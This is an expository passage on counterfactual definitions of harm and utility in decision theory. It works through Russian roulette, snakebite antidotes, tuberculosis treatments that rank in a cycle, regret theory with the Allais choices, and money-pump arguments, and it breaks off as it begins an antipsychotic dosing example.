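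Pearl's most general reply was that a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion resting on it has no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences will provide a test of the assumption. Asymmetric utility, which gives extra weight to a death caused by treatment, is a counterexample. A doctor with such a utility prefers the inert drug to the one that saves some mild patients and kills as many others, so the assumption about individual outcomes has a practical consequence. But the survival rate is three quarters with either drug, so the doctor never finds out whether the assumption was right.

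Pearl's argument is stronger when he compares fixed outcomes to negative numbers, which nobody observes in isolation but which are useful in calculations whose results people can check. An average effect is one such result. It depends only on the two survival rates, so assuming fixed outcomes to derive it does not change the answer.

In the same issue, James Robins and Sander Greenland accused Dawid of focusing too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everyone complies with the assigned treatment. They argued that researchers who work with observational data, or with trials in which people don't comply, can't avoid counterfactuals or something logically equivalent. But someone can accept this and still doubt that individual outcomes are fixed. Greenland had already written about random potential outcomes in 1987, and Robins did so with Tyler VanderWeele in 2012.

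### Random potential outcomes

If potential outcomes are random, each person i has a probability of survival under each action, pᵢ(a), and Y(a) is the result of a chance process with that probability. The effect of treatment on person i is pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0), which can be any number from −1 to 1. Fixed outcomes are the special case in which every pᵢ(a) is 0 or 1.

Suppose every mild patient in the hospital has a 75 per cent chance of surviving with the drug and the same chance without it. The survival rates are the same as before, but no patient's outcomes are fixed in advance, as Carla's are, and the drug does not change anyone's chance of survival. If the two chance processes are independent, the probability that a patient would live without the drug and die with it is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. Whether the drug harms such a patient depends on whether one compares the patient's outcomes or chances.

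Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the idea that a person's outcome under an action can be random to a 1935 paper by Neyman and two colleagues, who called the random part "technical errors". The idea requires a weaker version of the stable unit treatment value assumption, because a person's outcome can vary even when the treatment has no hidden versions. Mathematically, one can always turn random outcomes into fixed ones by treating the result of each chance process as an unknown feature of the person. With a standard utility, the two descriptions lead to the same decisions.

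Structural causal models can also include this kind of chance. In the models described earlier, the same noise e produces both Y(0) and Y(1). *Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) introduces a separate noise term for each action, so that even a fully described patient has only a probability of surviving under the action not taken. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. It agrees with Dawid that universal determinism is an unwarranted assumption, and argues that some realistic models include every cause but still don't determine every outcome. It then extends Pearl's account of counterfactuals to such models.

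### Two games of Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that the choice between fixed and random outcomes matters once a utility is asymmetric. They imagine someone who must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, each containing one bullet. The default gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven, so the risk of death is 1/6 with the first and 1/7 with the second. If the two outcomes are independent, the principal strata are:

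| | Survives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Survives with six chambers | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Dies with six chambers | 6/42 | 1/42 |

Switching to the second gun would save the player with probability 6/42 and kill them with probability 5/42. Gelman and Mikhaeil use the weights from Christy and Kowalski's rule, in which a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost. The expected advantage of switching is then

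½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the player should keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this "makes no sense", and it is hard to disagree.

A small asymmetry is enough to produce this result. If a caused death counts r times as much as a life saved, the advantage of switching is proportional to 6 − 5r. This is negative when r is above 6/5, so a player who gives caused deaths a quarter more weight than saved lives prefers the six-chamber gun. When the guns are more alike, the asymmetry can be even smaller. With 100 and 101 chambers, the preference reverses when r is above 100/99.

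The result does depend on the two guns' outcomes being independent. Suppose that instead of a spin, a machine draws one random number between 0 and 1, and the six-chamber gun would fire if the number was below 1/6 and the seven-chamber gun if it was below 1/7. Anyone who survives the six-chamber gun would also survive the seven-chamber gun. Switching then saves the player with probability 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42 and never kills them, so it is better for every r. In general, if switching kills the player with probability h, its advantage under Gelman and Mikhaeil's weights is 1/84 − h/2, which is negative when h is above 1/42.

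The player's risk with each gun is the same whether the guns have separate spins or share a random number. A player with an asymmetric utility would still want to know which is the case before choosing. Independence is the natural assumption for two separate spins, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* also adopts it. But the player will spin only one cylinder. Someone who agrees with Dawid would say there is no fact about where the bullet would have stopped in the other gun, and so no fact about whether switching killed the player.

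### Averaging within each person first

A standard utility would avoid the problem, but Gelman and Mikhaeil consider that solution "too easy", because it gives up the principle of doing no harm. They propose to keep the asymmetry and make the potential outcomes random. The utility of each gun for a player is the player's probability of survival with it, and the asymmetric weights apply to the difference between those probabilities:

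1. With six chambers, the player's probability of survival is 5/6. (The paper misprints this as 1/6 in one place, but the sum uses 5/6.)
2. With seven chambers, it is 6/7.
3. The difference, 1/42, is a gain, so it counts for half. The advantage of switching is 1/84.

The player now chooses the safer gun. The original calculation compared the outcomes in each possible case, applied the weights and then averaged, whereas the new one averages before applying the weights. When losses count for more than gains, averaging first can only make switching look better, because a player's possible gains and losses can cancel before the extra weight on losses is applied.

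Like interventionist harm, the measure compares a person's chances under two actions. Interventionist harm uses the chances among people with the same known features, whereas Gelman and Mikhaeil also account for features nobody has observed. They illustrate this with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works for everyone except the sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the seventh who have another condition, unrelated to the first. Doctors don't know who has which condition and can give only one antidote.

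The new antidote would save 6/42 of patients and kill 5/42, the same proportions as the second gun. Averaging within each person changes nothing this time, because everyone's probability of survival with a given antidote is either 0 or 1. The advantage of the new antidote remains −1/21, and the doctors keep the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept this result. One reason they give for preferring the status quo in such cases is that changing who lives and who dies is a kind of social engineering, which reduces people's control over their own lives. They say this objection doesn't apply to the second gun, because switching to it doesn't harm any identifiable person.

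However, a bitten patient who knows nothing about their own genes is in the same position as the player. Their chance of survival is 5/6 with the old antidote and 6/7 with the new one, so if they want to live they will ask for the new one. The genetic explanation matters more afterwards, because if a patient dies after the new antidote, a test could show that the old one would have saved them. Their family would then have a grievance that a player's family could not get from examining the guns. That could be a reason for compensation, but it is a weaker reason to choose the antidote with which more people die.

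In Gelman and Mikhaeil's next example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could take a step so that it loses those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed under each action. The step would keep 6/42 of customers who would otherwise leave and lose 5/42 who would otherwise stay, the same shares as before. But these two groups don't differ in any way that matters, so Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat the outcomes as random. For them, the right description depends on why someone wants an asymmetric utility, rather than on whether the outcomes are fixed. They regard this as an advantage because people then have to say what they count as harm.

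The outcomes of many treatments depend on both lasting traits and chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of headaches, some of which are migraines that don't respond to the current treatment. To use invented numbers, suppose half of the patients have migraines, and a new treatment would reliably relieve 30 per cent of them. For the other half, whose headaches respond by chance, it would lower the probability of relief from 60 to 50 per cent. With gains counted at half weight, the migraine patients contribute ½ × 0.3 × ½ = 0.075 to the advantage of the new treatment. If we average within each person first, the others contribute −½ × 0.1 = −0.05. The total is 0.025, in favour of the new treatment.

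If we instead treat the other patients' outcomes as fixed and independent, 20 per cent of them gain and 30 per cent lose. They contribute ½ × (½ × 0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1, so the total is −0.025, which counts against the new treatment. Averaging first still leaves some of the asymmetry. If the new treatment lowered the other patients' probability of relief to 40 per cent, it would still relieve more people overall, 35 per cent against 30. But the total would be 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025, because the losses would fall on one group and the gains on another.

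### The reply from Koch, Imai and Strzalecki

Koch and colleagues deny that the roulette example discredits asymmetric utility. They argue that a judge choosing between release and cash bail faces the same odds and can reasonably prefer release. They add that the United States Supreme Court recognized the conflict between individual liberty and public safety in *United States v. Salerno*.

The bail example shows that a figure of −1/21 is not absurd in itself, but a standard utility that counted the burden of bail could also favour release. A better test of comparing individual outcomes would be a choice between two equally burdensome forms of supervision, with rearrest rates of 1/6 and 1/7. A judge who preferred the form with the higher rearrest rate would look much like the player who keeps the six-chamber gun.

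Koch and colleagues also argue that random outcomes are irrelevant. Fixed and random outcomes can have the same joint distribution in the population, and the expected value of a counterfactual utility depends only on that distribution, so it is −1/21 for the two guns either way. The answer changes because of the averaging. Gelman and Mikhaeil make the same observation about the order of the steps, but they need random outcomes to say which averages to take first.

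A more serious objection is that there are several ways to apply the weights to averages. The original utility is defined only for survival and death, so someone has to choose its value for a probability of survival such as 5/6. Each formula in this table gives ½ for a life saved, −1 for a life lost and 0 when the outcome is the same, where y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes with six and seven chambers.

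| How to score a switch from y₀ to y₁ | Result for 5/6 and 6/7 | Choice |
| :--- | :---: | :--- |
| half of any increase, or minus the whole of any decrease | 1/84 | seven chambers |
| ½ for any increase, −1 for any decrease | 1/2 | seven chambers |
| ½(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁) | −1/21 | six chambers |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use the first formula. Koch and colleagues attribute to them the second formula, which gives a different number but the same choice of gun. The third formula gives the original answer again, and there are infinitely many other formulas.

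Gelman and Mikhaeil have a good reason to reject the third formula. As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, it is equivalent to assuming that the two outcomes are independent and comparing them case by case, which is the calculation that averaging was supposed to replace. It is harder to choose between the first two formulas, which can also give different results. In the headache example, where the new treatment lowers the other patients' probability of relief from 60 to 50 per cent, the first formula gives 0.025. The second gives 0.075 − 0.5 = −0.425, because it counts every one of those patients as a full loss, however small the decrease. The first seems more sensible because it accounts for the size of the change, but this is an additional judgement that doesn't follow from the original weights for life and death.

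Koch and colleagues' last objection is that averaging usually removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. With the first two formulas, the player switches exactly when the second gun has the higher survival rate, as they would with a standard utility. Koch and colleagues prove a general version for two actions. Under mild conditions, any utility applied to averages recommends the same action as some rule that scores each action by its own average outcome. (They also show that averaging first can violate one of the axioms of expected utility.)

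For the guns, Gelman and Mikhaeil wanted this result, since they think the principle of doing no harm does not apply there. The proof is a weaker objection to the rest of their proposal, because it averages over everyone with the same recorded features, whereas they average over the chance that affects each person separately. If nobody has recorded the patients' genes, the proof's averages for the two antidotes are 5/6 and 6/7, and the first formula favours the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil's method favours the old one, so the asymmetry still affects the decision.

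Gelman does not seem very attached to the asymmetry itself. In a 2026 blog post about the paper by Koch and colleagues, Gelman admitted to not seeing the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals. *Russian roulette* argues that if people want such a utility, they need random potential outcomes.

They would then also need to know how much of the variation in outcomes is due to chance. Suppose that a share s of snakebite patients respond to the antidotes according to their genes, as described above, and that for the rest survival depends on luck, with the same probabilities as in roulette. The advantage of the new antidote is −1/21 for the first group and 1/84 for the second, which averages to (1 − 5s)/84. The doctors should therefore switch if s is less than one fifth and keep the old antidote if s is more. They can't learn from a trial whether s is above or below one fifth, because the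 survival rates are 5/6 and 6/7 for every value of s. They might learn this from genetic research, but if that led to a test for the two conditions, doctors could give every patient in the first group an antidote that worked, except the one in 42 who had both conditions and would die.

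## Whether preferences over unrealised outcomes are consistent

When there are three or more treatments to choose from, as there often are in hospitals, a rule that compares potential outcomes can rank strong antibiotics above no treatment, weak antibiotics above strong ones, and no treatment above weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud constructed such a case, and concluded in the published version of their paper (2026) that the usual notion of counterfactual harm is inadequate for decisions when outcomes have more than two values.

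### Three treatments for tuberculosis

The patients in the example have latent tuberculosis. After a year, each will have one of six outcomes, ranked from worst to best:

1. death from tuberculosis,
2. tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics,
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics,
4. latent tuberculosis, as before,
5. a cure with side effects,
6. a cure without side effects.

Strong antibiotics cause nausea for months, so many patients fail to complete the course and develop the resistant form. Weak antibiotics cause no side effects but seldom cure anyone. The numbers are invented:

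| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Mean rank |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :---: |
| None | rank 1, for 1/6 of patients | rank 4, for 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | rank 2, for 1/2 | rank 5, for 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | rank 3, for 5/6 | rank 6, for 1/6 | 3.5 |

The hospital switches to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Strong antibiotics harm a patient only if they turn latent tuberculosis (rank 4) into the most resistant form (rank 2). Half of all patients get that form when they take strong antibiotics. For up to a sixth of all patients it might be an improvement, because they would otherwise have died. The share harmed is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2, and everyone else benefits. The same reasoning gives limits for the other two switches:

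| Switch | Share who benefit | Share harmed | If outcomes are independent |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| from none to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 7/12 benefit, 5/12 harmed |
| from strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 7/12 benefit, 5/12 harmed |
| from weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 25/36 benefit, 11/36 harmed |

After making all three switches, the hospital treats nobody, as it did at the start. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from sets of dice in which each die usually beats one of the others. In this example, the dice would have the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 for no treatment; 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 for strong antibiotics; and 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 for weak antibiotics.

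Knowing the joint distribution would not help the hospital. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the others too. (Their appendix misprints one entry, which this table corrects.)

| Share of patients | None | Strong | Weak |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

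Each of the three switches benefits exactly two thirds of these patients. Sawant and Stensrud say that the circle disappears only if the outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated, in which case the first two switches harm as many people as they help. But a hospital that follows the rule is still inconsistent in that case, because it is indifferent between no treatment and strong antibiotics, and between strong and weak antibiotics, yet prefers no treatment to weak antibiotics.

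### Why the comparisons run in a circle

One cause is that the rule counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud point out that, under this rule, saving a sixth of patients from death counts for no more than sparing a sixth the side effects of a cure. If the hospital instead used the ranks as utilities, the gains and losses from any switch would sum to zero, because all three treatments have a mean rank of 3.5. The hospital would be indifferent among them.

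The other cause is that the baseline changes, since each successful treatment becomes the standard of care against which the hospital judges the next. Strong antibiotics are "better" compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics are then "better" compared with strong ones.

Removing either cause breaks the circle. Suppose the hospital keeps moving the baseline but measures harm by its size and penalizes it with a harm aversion of λ. It then accepts a switch only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the expected harm. Any series of switches that harms someone must therefore raise expected utility, so it can't lead back to the start. If the hospital would accept two switches in a row, it would also accept switching directly from the first treatment to the last, because no patient can lose more in the direct switch than in the two steps combined.

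This hospital keeps whichever treatment it already has, because all three treatments have the same mean rank and every switch harms someone. Its preferences therefore don't form a circle. Counting patients doesn't create a circle either when the only outcomes are survival and death, because all gains and losses are then the same size.

Giving harmed patients more weight than those who benefit can also stop the hospital from switching in a circle. If outcomes are independent, the first two switches benefit 1.4 times as many patients as they harm. A hospital that gives each harmed patient up to 1.4 times the weight of one who benefits still goes round the circle, but with any higher weight it never starts treating anyone.

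### One default gives each treatment one score

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. If the hospital keeps that default fixed, each treatment has a single score and the scores can't run in a circle. Take no treatment as the default, ranks as utilities, and independent outcomes:

- Strong antibiotics harm a patient who falls from rank 4 to rank 2. The loss is 2 and its probability is 5/6 × 1/2, so the expected harm is 5/6.
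- Weak antibiotics harm a patient who falls from rank 4 to rank 3. The loss is 1 and its probability is 5/6 × 5/6, so the expected harm is 25/36.
- No treatment has an expected harm of 0, because it is the default.

The harm-penalised utilities are 3.5 for no treatment, 3.5 − 25λ/36 for weak antibiotics and 3.5 − 5λ/6 for strong ones. For any λ above zero, the no-treatment option ranks first and strong antibiotics rank last.

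Comparing every option with a fixed default gives a consistent ranking, even if the hospital only counts how many patients benefit and how many are harmed. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit 7/12 of patients and harm 5/12, a net gain of 1/6. Weak antibiotics benefit 11/36 and harm 25/36, a net loss of 7/18. The hospital therefore ranks strong antibiotics first, no treatment second and weak antibiotics third. But it has to ignore the direct comparison between the two drugs, in which 7/12 of patients would do better on the weak one.

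The order also depends on the default. The table gives the expected harm of each treatment, again with ranks as utilities:

| Default | None | Strong | Weak |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| None | 0 | 5/6 | 25/36 |
| Strong | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Weak | 25/36 | 5/6 | 0 |

Whichever option is the default ranks best, because the mean ranks are equal. So the tuberculosis example shows how much the results of Richens and colleagues' measure depend on the choice of default, not that the measure is inconsistent. The example also describes a realistic way to lose track of the default, since researchers often test a new drug against the current treatment.

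Interventionist harm, which Sawant and Stensrud prefer, needs no default, but its ranking of the treatments depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have an expected utility of 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, with no treatment at about 6.7, weak antibiotics at about 5.8 and strong ones at 5. The hospital has to decide how bad it is to live with latent or resistant tuberculosis, which seems easier to discuss with patients than which default is correct.

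### Four axioms and a longer description of outcomes

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utility in a different way, by asking what exactly a consistent agent has to rank. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply to prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, it finds p at least as good as r.
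- **Independence.** If the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a gamble between p and r to a gamble between q and r with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents computer-checked proofs of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, describes independence as often the most controversial of these axioms.

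Koch and colleagues keep the axioms but expand the description of an outcome to include the action, the patient's covariates and all the patient's potential outcomes. For example, one prospect might be that the doctor gives the drug in a population where it would save a quarter of patients and kill another quarter. Preferences over such prospects satisfy the four axioms exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Only the zero point and unit of that utility are arbitrary. Mathematically, this is the original theorem applied to a new set of outcomes.

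Completeness is a demanding axiom here because the agent must compare giving a drug in one population with withholding it in another, and must rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as treating exactly the patients whom the drug would save. Koch and colleagues require these comparisons because, if we see an agent's choices in only one population, we can add any amount to the utility of everyone in a principal stratum, whatever the action, without changing those choices. We then can't tell whether the agent thinks it worse to treat Carla, whom the drug would kill, than to treat Grace, who would die anyway.

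Two further axioms pick out the narrower kinds of utility. One is the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. If two patients have the same covariates and both survive after treatment, but only one would have died without it, then under this axiom the agent must be indifferent between treating one and treating the other. The two cases therefore have the same utility. Since this holds for every such pair, the utility can't depend on the outcome without treatment, which makes it a standard utility.

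Additive utility results from a weaker axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual correlation. The agent may care about the outcomes of actions not taken, but not about how they go together within a person. Because the agent also compares the same action in different populations, the condition that the advantage of treating had to meet now applies to the utility of each action a separately:

u(a, 1, 1) + u(a, 0, 0) = u(a, 1, 0) + u(a, 0, 1),

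so the intercept, which could previously combine the potential outcomes in any way, has to be additive too.

With only two actions, an additive utility and some standard utility lead to the same choices in any one population, but the two axioms still differ. Suppose a doctor withholds a drug in two towns and everyone dies. The drug would have saved everyone in the first town and nobody in the second. An agent with a standard utility is indifferent between the towns, but an agent with an additive utility can find the first worse because the doctor could have saved the people there.

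### What becomes of the circle

On this view, "strong antibiotics" isn't a prospect, because it leaves out the outcomes of the alternative. "Strong antibiotics rather than none" is one prospect, and "strong antibiotics rather than weak" is another. Suppose a patient counts as 1 if they do better than they would have on the alternative, and as 0 otherwise. With independent outcomes, the hospital's six prospects have these expected utilities:

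| Prospect | Expected utility |
| :--- | :---: |
| no treatment rather than weak | 25/36 |
| strong rather than no treatment | 21/36 |
| weak rather than strong | 21/36 |
| no treatment rather than strong | 15/36 |
| strong rather than weak | 15/36 |
| weak rather than no treatment | 11/36 |

The six numbers form an ordinary ranking, so transitivity holds. The hospital still makes the same three choices, but they no longer form a cycle because no two of them share a prospect.

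This answers the charge of formal inconsistency, but it does not settle which drug the hospital should buy. The hospital has to choose a treatment, such as strong antibiotics, while the ranking covers comparisons, such as strong antibiotics rather than none. Koch and colleagues therefore consider two ways of turning the ranking back into preferences over treatments and their realised outcomes.

On a menu-dependent reading, only the options now available count. If these are no treatment and strong antibiotics, the hospital chooses strong antibiotics. If weak antibiotics are also available, it might score each treatment by how many of the others that treatment beats for a given patient. The average scores are 40/36 for no treatment, 36/36 for strong antibiotics and 32/36 for weak ones, so the hospital now chooses no treatment. Adding a drug it doesn't want has led it to stop using another.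 This violates the economist Amartya Sen's α condition, which requires an option chosen from a large menu to be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.

A context-dependent reading fixes the list of relevant options in advance, including any that are out of stock, and scores every treatment against that list. The scores above then always apply, so the hospital prefers no treatment to strong antibiotics even when it can't get weak ones. Koch and colleagues think this is the natural reading for someone who wants the best of three treatments. The resulting preferences are always transitive, but the preference between two treatments may depend on a third that is unavailable.

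Preferences under additive utilities can also depend on context. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, option a always succeeds and option b succeeds half the time. The agent values a at 1 if a third option, c, would have failed and at 0 if c would have succeeded. It values b at 1 if b succeeds and at 0 if b fails. If c succeeds a quarter of the time, a is worth 3/4 and b is worth 1/2, so the agent prefers a. If c succeeds three quarters of the time, a is worth 1/4, so the agent prefers b.

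A further result shows how little room there is between these readings. Koch and colleagues assume that it makes no difference which of two options comes first in the description. The menu-dependent reading is then transitive for all options and all joint distributions only if the utility leads to the same choices as a standard utility. To see why, suppose an agent prefers a to b under one joint distribution and b to a under another, although the marginal distributions don't change. Add a third option, c, whose outcomes always match those of b, so that the agent is indifferent between b and c. If the outcomes of a and b are paired in the first way and those of a and c in the second, the agent prefers a to b and c to a, which is a circle. (No single population could contain all three pairings, but the theorem allows each pair of options its own joint distribution. The tuberculosis example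 needs no such licence.)

Koch and colleagues adapted this result from work by Lanzani and from Bikhchandani and Segal's 2011 paper, *Transitive Regret*. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) refutes that paper's proposition that anyone with a transitive and continuous regret-based preference must be indifferent between options with the same distribution. Bikhchandani and Segal returned to the question in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (2024), with explicit conditions of continuity and monotonicity. The argument about a copied option doesn't depend on the refuted proposition.

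### Regret and the Allais choices

Economists encountered these problems long before statisticians did. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) explored the idea that expected utility theory seems to fail because money alone doesn't describe an outcome fully enough. People may feel regret when they learn that another option would have paid more, and may give up some money to avoid that regret. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory in the same year.

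Koch and colleagues apply Bell's theory to a pair of choices from an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. The pair is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

- In the first choice, people can have an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Most take the certain $3,000.
- In the second choice, they can have a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 or a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Most try for the $4,000.

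No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices. If receiving nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that u(3000) is greater than 0.8 u(4000), and the second implies that it is less. The second choice offers the same options as the first, but with only a 25 per cent chance of playing. The independence axiom, applied to money alone, therefore requires the same preference in both.

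Bell's theory is the source of the earlier formula for regret, y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)), where y′ is what the other option would have paid. Subtracting the utility of one option from that of the other shows how much a gap of x dollars between them weighs in the decision:

Q(x) = x + exp(λx) − exp(−λx).

With λ = 0.003, Q is about 1,020 for a gap of $1,000, 11,103 for $3,000 and 166,755 for $4,000. In the first choice, the risky option pays $1,000 more with probability 0.8 and $3,000 less with probability 0.2. Its advantage is 0.8 × 1,020 − 0.2 × 11,103, or about −1,405, so the person takes the certain $3,000.

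For the second choice, suppose the two options are independent. The option with the larger prize then pays $1,000 more with probability 0.05, $4,000 more with probability 0.15 and $3,000 less with probability 0.2. Its advantage is about 51 + 25,013 − 2,221 = 22,843, so the person chooses the chance of $4,000. Both choices match those of most people in the experiment.

Bell's formula fits both choices only by making regret implausibly strong. With λ = 0.003, the regret of getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. Even the smallest λ that produces both choices, about 0.0023, makes that regret worse than losing $10,000. The general idea doesn't have this fault, because it needs only that large gaps weigh disproportionately more than small ones. For example, setting Q(x) to the gap in thousands of dollars raised to the power 1.5 gives advantages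 of about −0.24 and 0.21, which also fit the choices.

Regret theory also predicts that preferences can change when only the correlation between the options' outcomes changes, which standard utility can't predict. Suppose that a single draw from 100 tickets settles both options in the second choice, with tickets 1 to 20 winning the $4,000 and tickets 1 to 25 winning the $3,000. Each option's marginal distribution is unchanged, but the $4,000 option now pays $1,000 more than the other with probability 0.2 and $3,000 less with probability 0.05. These probabilities are a quarter of those in the first choice, so the option's advantage is a quarter of −1,405, or about −351, and the person should prefer the $3,000 option. An experimenter can choose whether the two options share a draw, but a doctor can't set the correlation between a patient's potential outcomes.

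Experiments on circular choices provide some evidence for regret. The economist Steven Humphrey describes experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which people violated transitivity in the way that regret theory predicts. But Humphrey mentions two rival explanations. People may have responded to how the choices were framed, or they may have given an outcome more weight because the description split it into several events.

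These findings concern how people choose, and they don't establish that a hospital should choose the same way. Gelman, responding to Koch and colleagues, said he had never thought the decision-theoretic concept of regret makes sense. A gambler may learn what the other lottery would have paid, but a patient almost never learns what the other treatment would have done, so a policy that gives regret extra weight in medicine needs a justification other than the patient's disappointment.

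### Can a fine enough description excuse any choice?

If an outcome may include everything the agent turned down, perhaps no choice could count as inconsistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states a general form of this objection, which it credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever an agent does, some utility function assigns that exact history a higher utility than any other, so consistency alone rules out no behaviour.

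Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, faced the same difficulty when they extended Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to counterfactuals. Besides Allais's paradox, they discuss an example by the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, Ann and Bob. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either of them directly. This preference makes no sense if only the result matters, because the average of two utilities can't be greater than both. It does make sense if Ann's getting the kidney is better when Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way.

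The economist Paul Samuelson and the philosopher John Broome doubted that something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Broome's solution was to include fairness or regret in the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this explains little unless one can say what makes an outcome fair. They agree with Broome that such additions need independent principles, since otherwise the theory would allow any choice. They add only facts about what would have happened under other conditions, and use these to explain both paradoxes.

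How well counterfactual utility withstands the objection depends on which axioms we use. Transitivity rules out very little. In the tuberculosis example, the three pairwise choices involve six different prospects, so any combination of choices satisfies it. Independence is more restrictive because it requires the agent to use the same utility in every population. Suppose a doctor would treat everyone in each of two towns, and then has to set a single policy for both. The advantage of treating everyone is an average of the two towns' advantages, so the doctor must treat them all. If the doctor refused, no counterfactual utility could explain it, and an observer could notice this without knowing any joint distribution.

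The axioms also exclude a proposal by Gelman and Mikhaeil to average outcomes before applying their weights. Treatment then gets a positive score if it raises the survival rate and a score of 0 if it lowers it. Koch and colleagues consider one population in which treatment would save everyone and another in which it would kill everyone. If 40 per cent of patients come from the first and 60 per cent from the second, treatment lowers the survival rate from 60 to 40 per cent, so it scores 0, the same as treating only people whom it would kill. Independence requires treating the mixture to be better than treating only those people, as it surely is.

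The objection is stronger when the observer doesn't know the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. A doctor who counts a caused death as three times as bad as a preventable one could consistently give or withhold a treatment that raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, depending on what the doctor believes about that distribution. Standard utility can also explain any single choice between two treatments, by assigning a suitable disutility to the action. But a utility stated in advance, such as Bell's formula with one free number, can turn out to be wrong.

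Consistency is also a weak requirement. A doctor who preferred to treat exactly the patients whom the drug would kill could satisfy all four axioms. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms don't determine which utility to adopt, and regard that choice as one for decision-makers rather than statisticians.

### Whether a money pump still works

The traditional argument for transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money forever. Gelman and Mikhaeil raised this worry about counterfactual utilities. Suppose a supplier charges the tuberculosis hospital a small fee for each change of treatment. The hospital pays to move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment, leaving it three fees poorer with its patients' treatment unchanged.

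Koch and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out these payments, because it shows only that the hospital's preferences are consistent once each prospect includes the rejected alternative. Described that way, the hospital began with no treatment rather than strong antibiotics, a prospect worth 15/36, and ended with no treatment rather than weak antibiotics, worth 25/36. It could argue that its payments bought this improvement. A gambler who pays for the relief of having avoided a worse option might make the same argument with some justification, but the hospital's patients don't benefit from a change in which drug it last rejected.

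The pump depends on the hospital comparing only two treatments at a time. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, show that under a generalised version of their theory, a person with circular pairwise preferences doesn't cycle endlessly or get pumped into bankruptcy. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, gave axioms that drop transitivity for choices between two acts and, for larger choices, let the preference between two acts depend on what else is available. If the tuberculosis hospital knows that the supplier will offer all three treatments, it can score them together. The option of no treatment scores highest, at 40/36, so the hospital stays with it and pays nothing.

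The supplier can't exploit a hospital that measures every treatment against the same default, even if the hospital considers the offers one by one, because it pays a fee only for a switch that raises its score. The supplier also can't exploit a hospital that changes its default but measures harm by its size, because that hospital never accepts a harmful switch unless it raises expected utility. The supplier can exploit a hospital only if it counts how many patients gain or lose rather than how much, changes its default after every purchase, and ignores the options it had before.

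## What the definitions change in medicine and the courts

Preferences can be consistent without changing what a doctor prescribes. Researchers have applied counterfactual definitions of harm and utility to data on a psychiatric drug, a hospital procedure, bail and help for the unemployed. In most of these studies, the counterfactual terms changed the recommended action, but a standard utility could often have produced the same change.

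### Two milligrams less of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues tried out their harm-penalised utility on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted in a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's symptoms, in points on a standard psychiatric scale. Utility equals this improvement, and the default action is to give no drug. For a patient who takes a milligrams a day, the model is

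Y(a) = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀.

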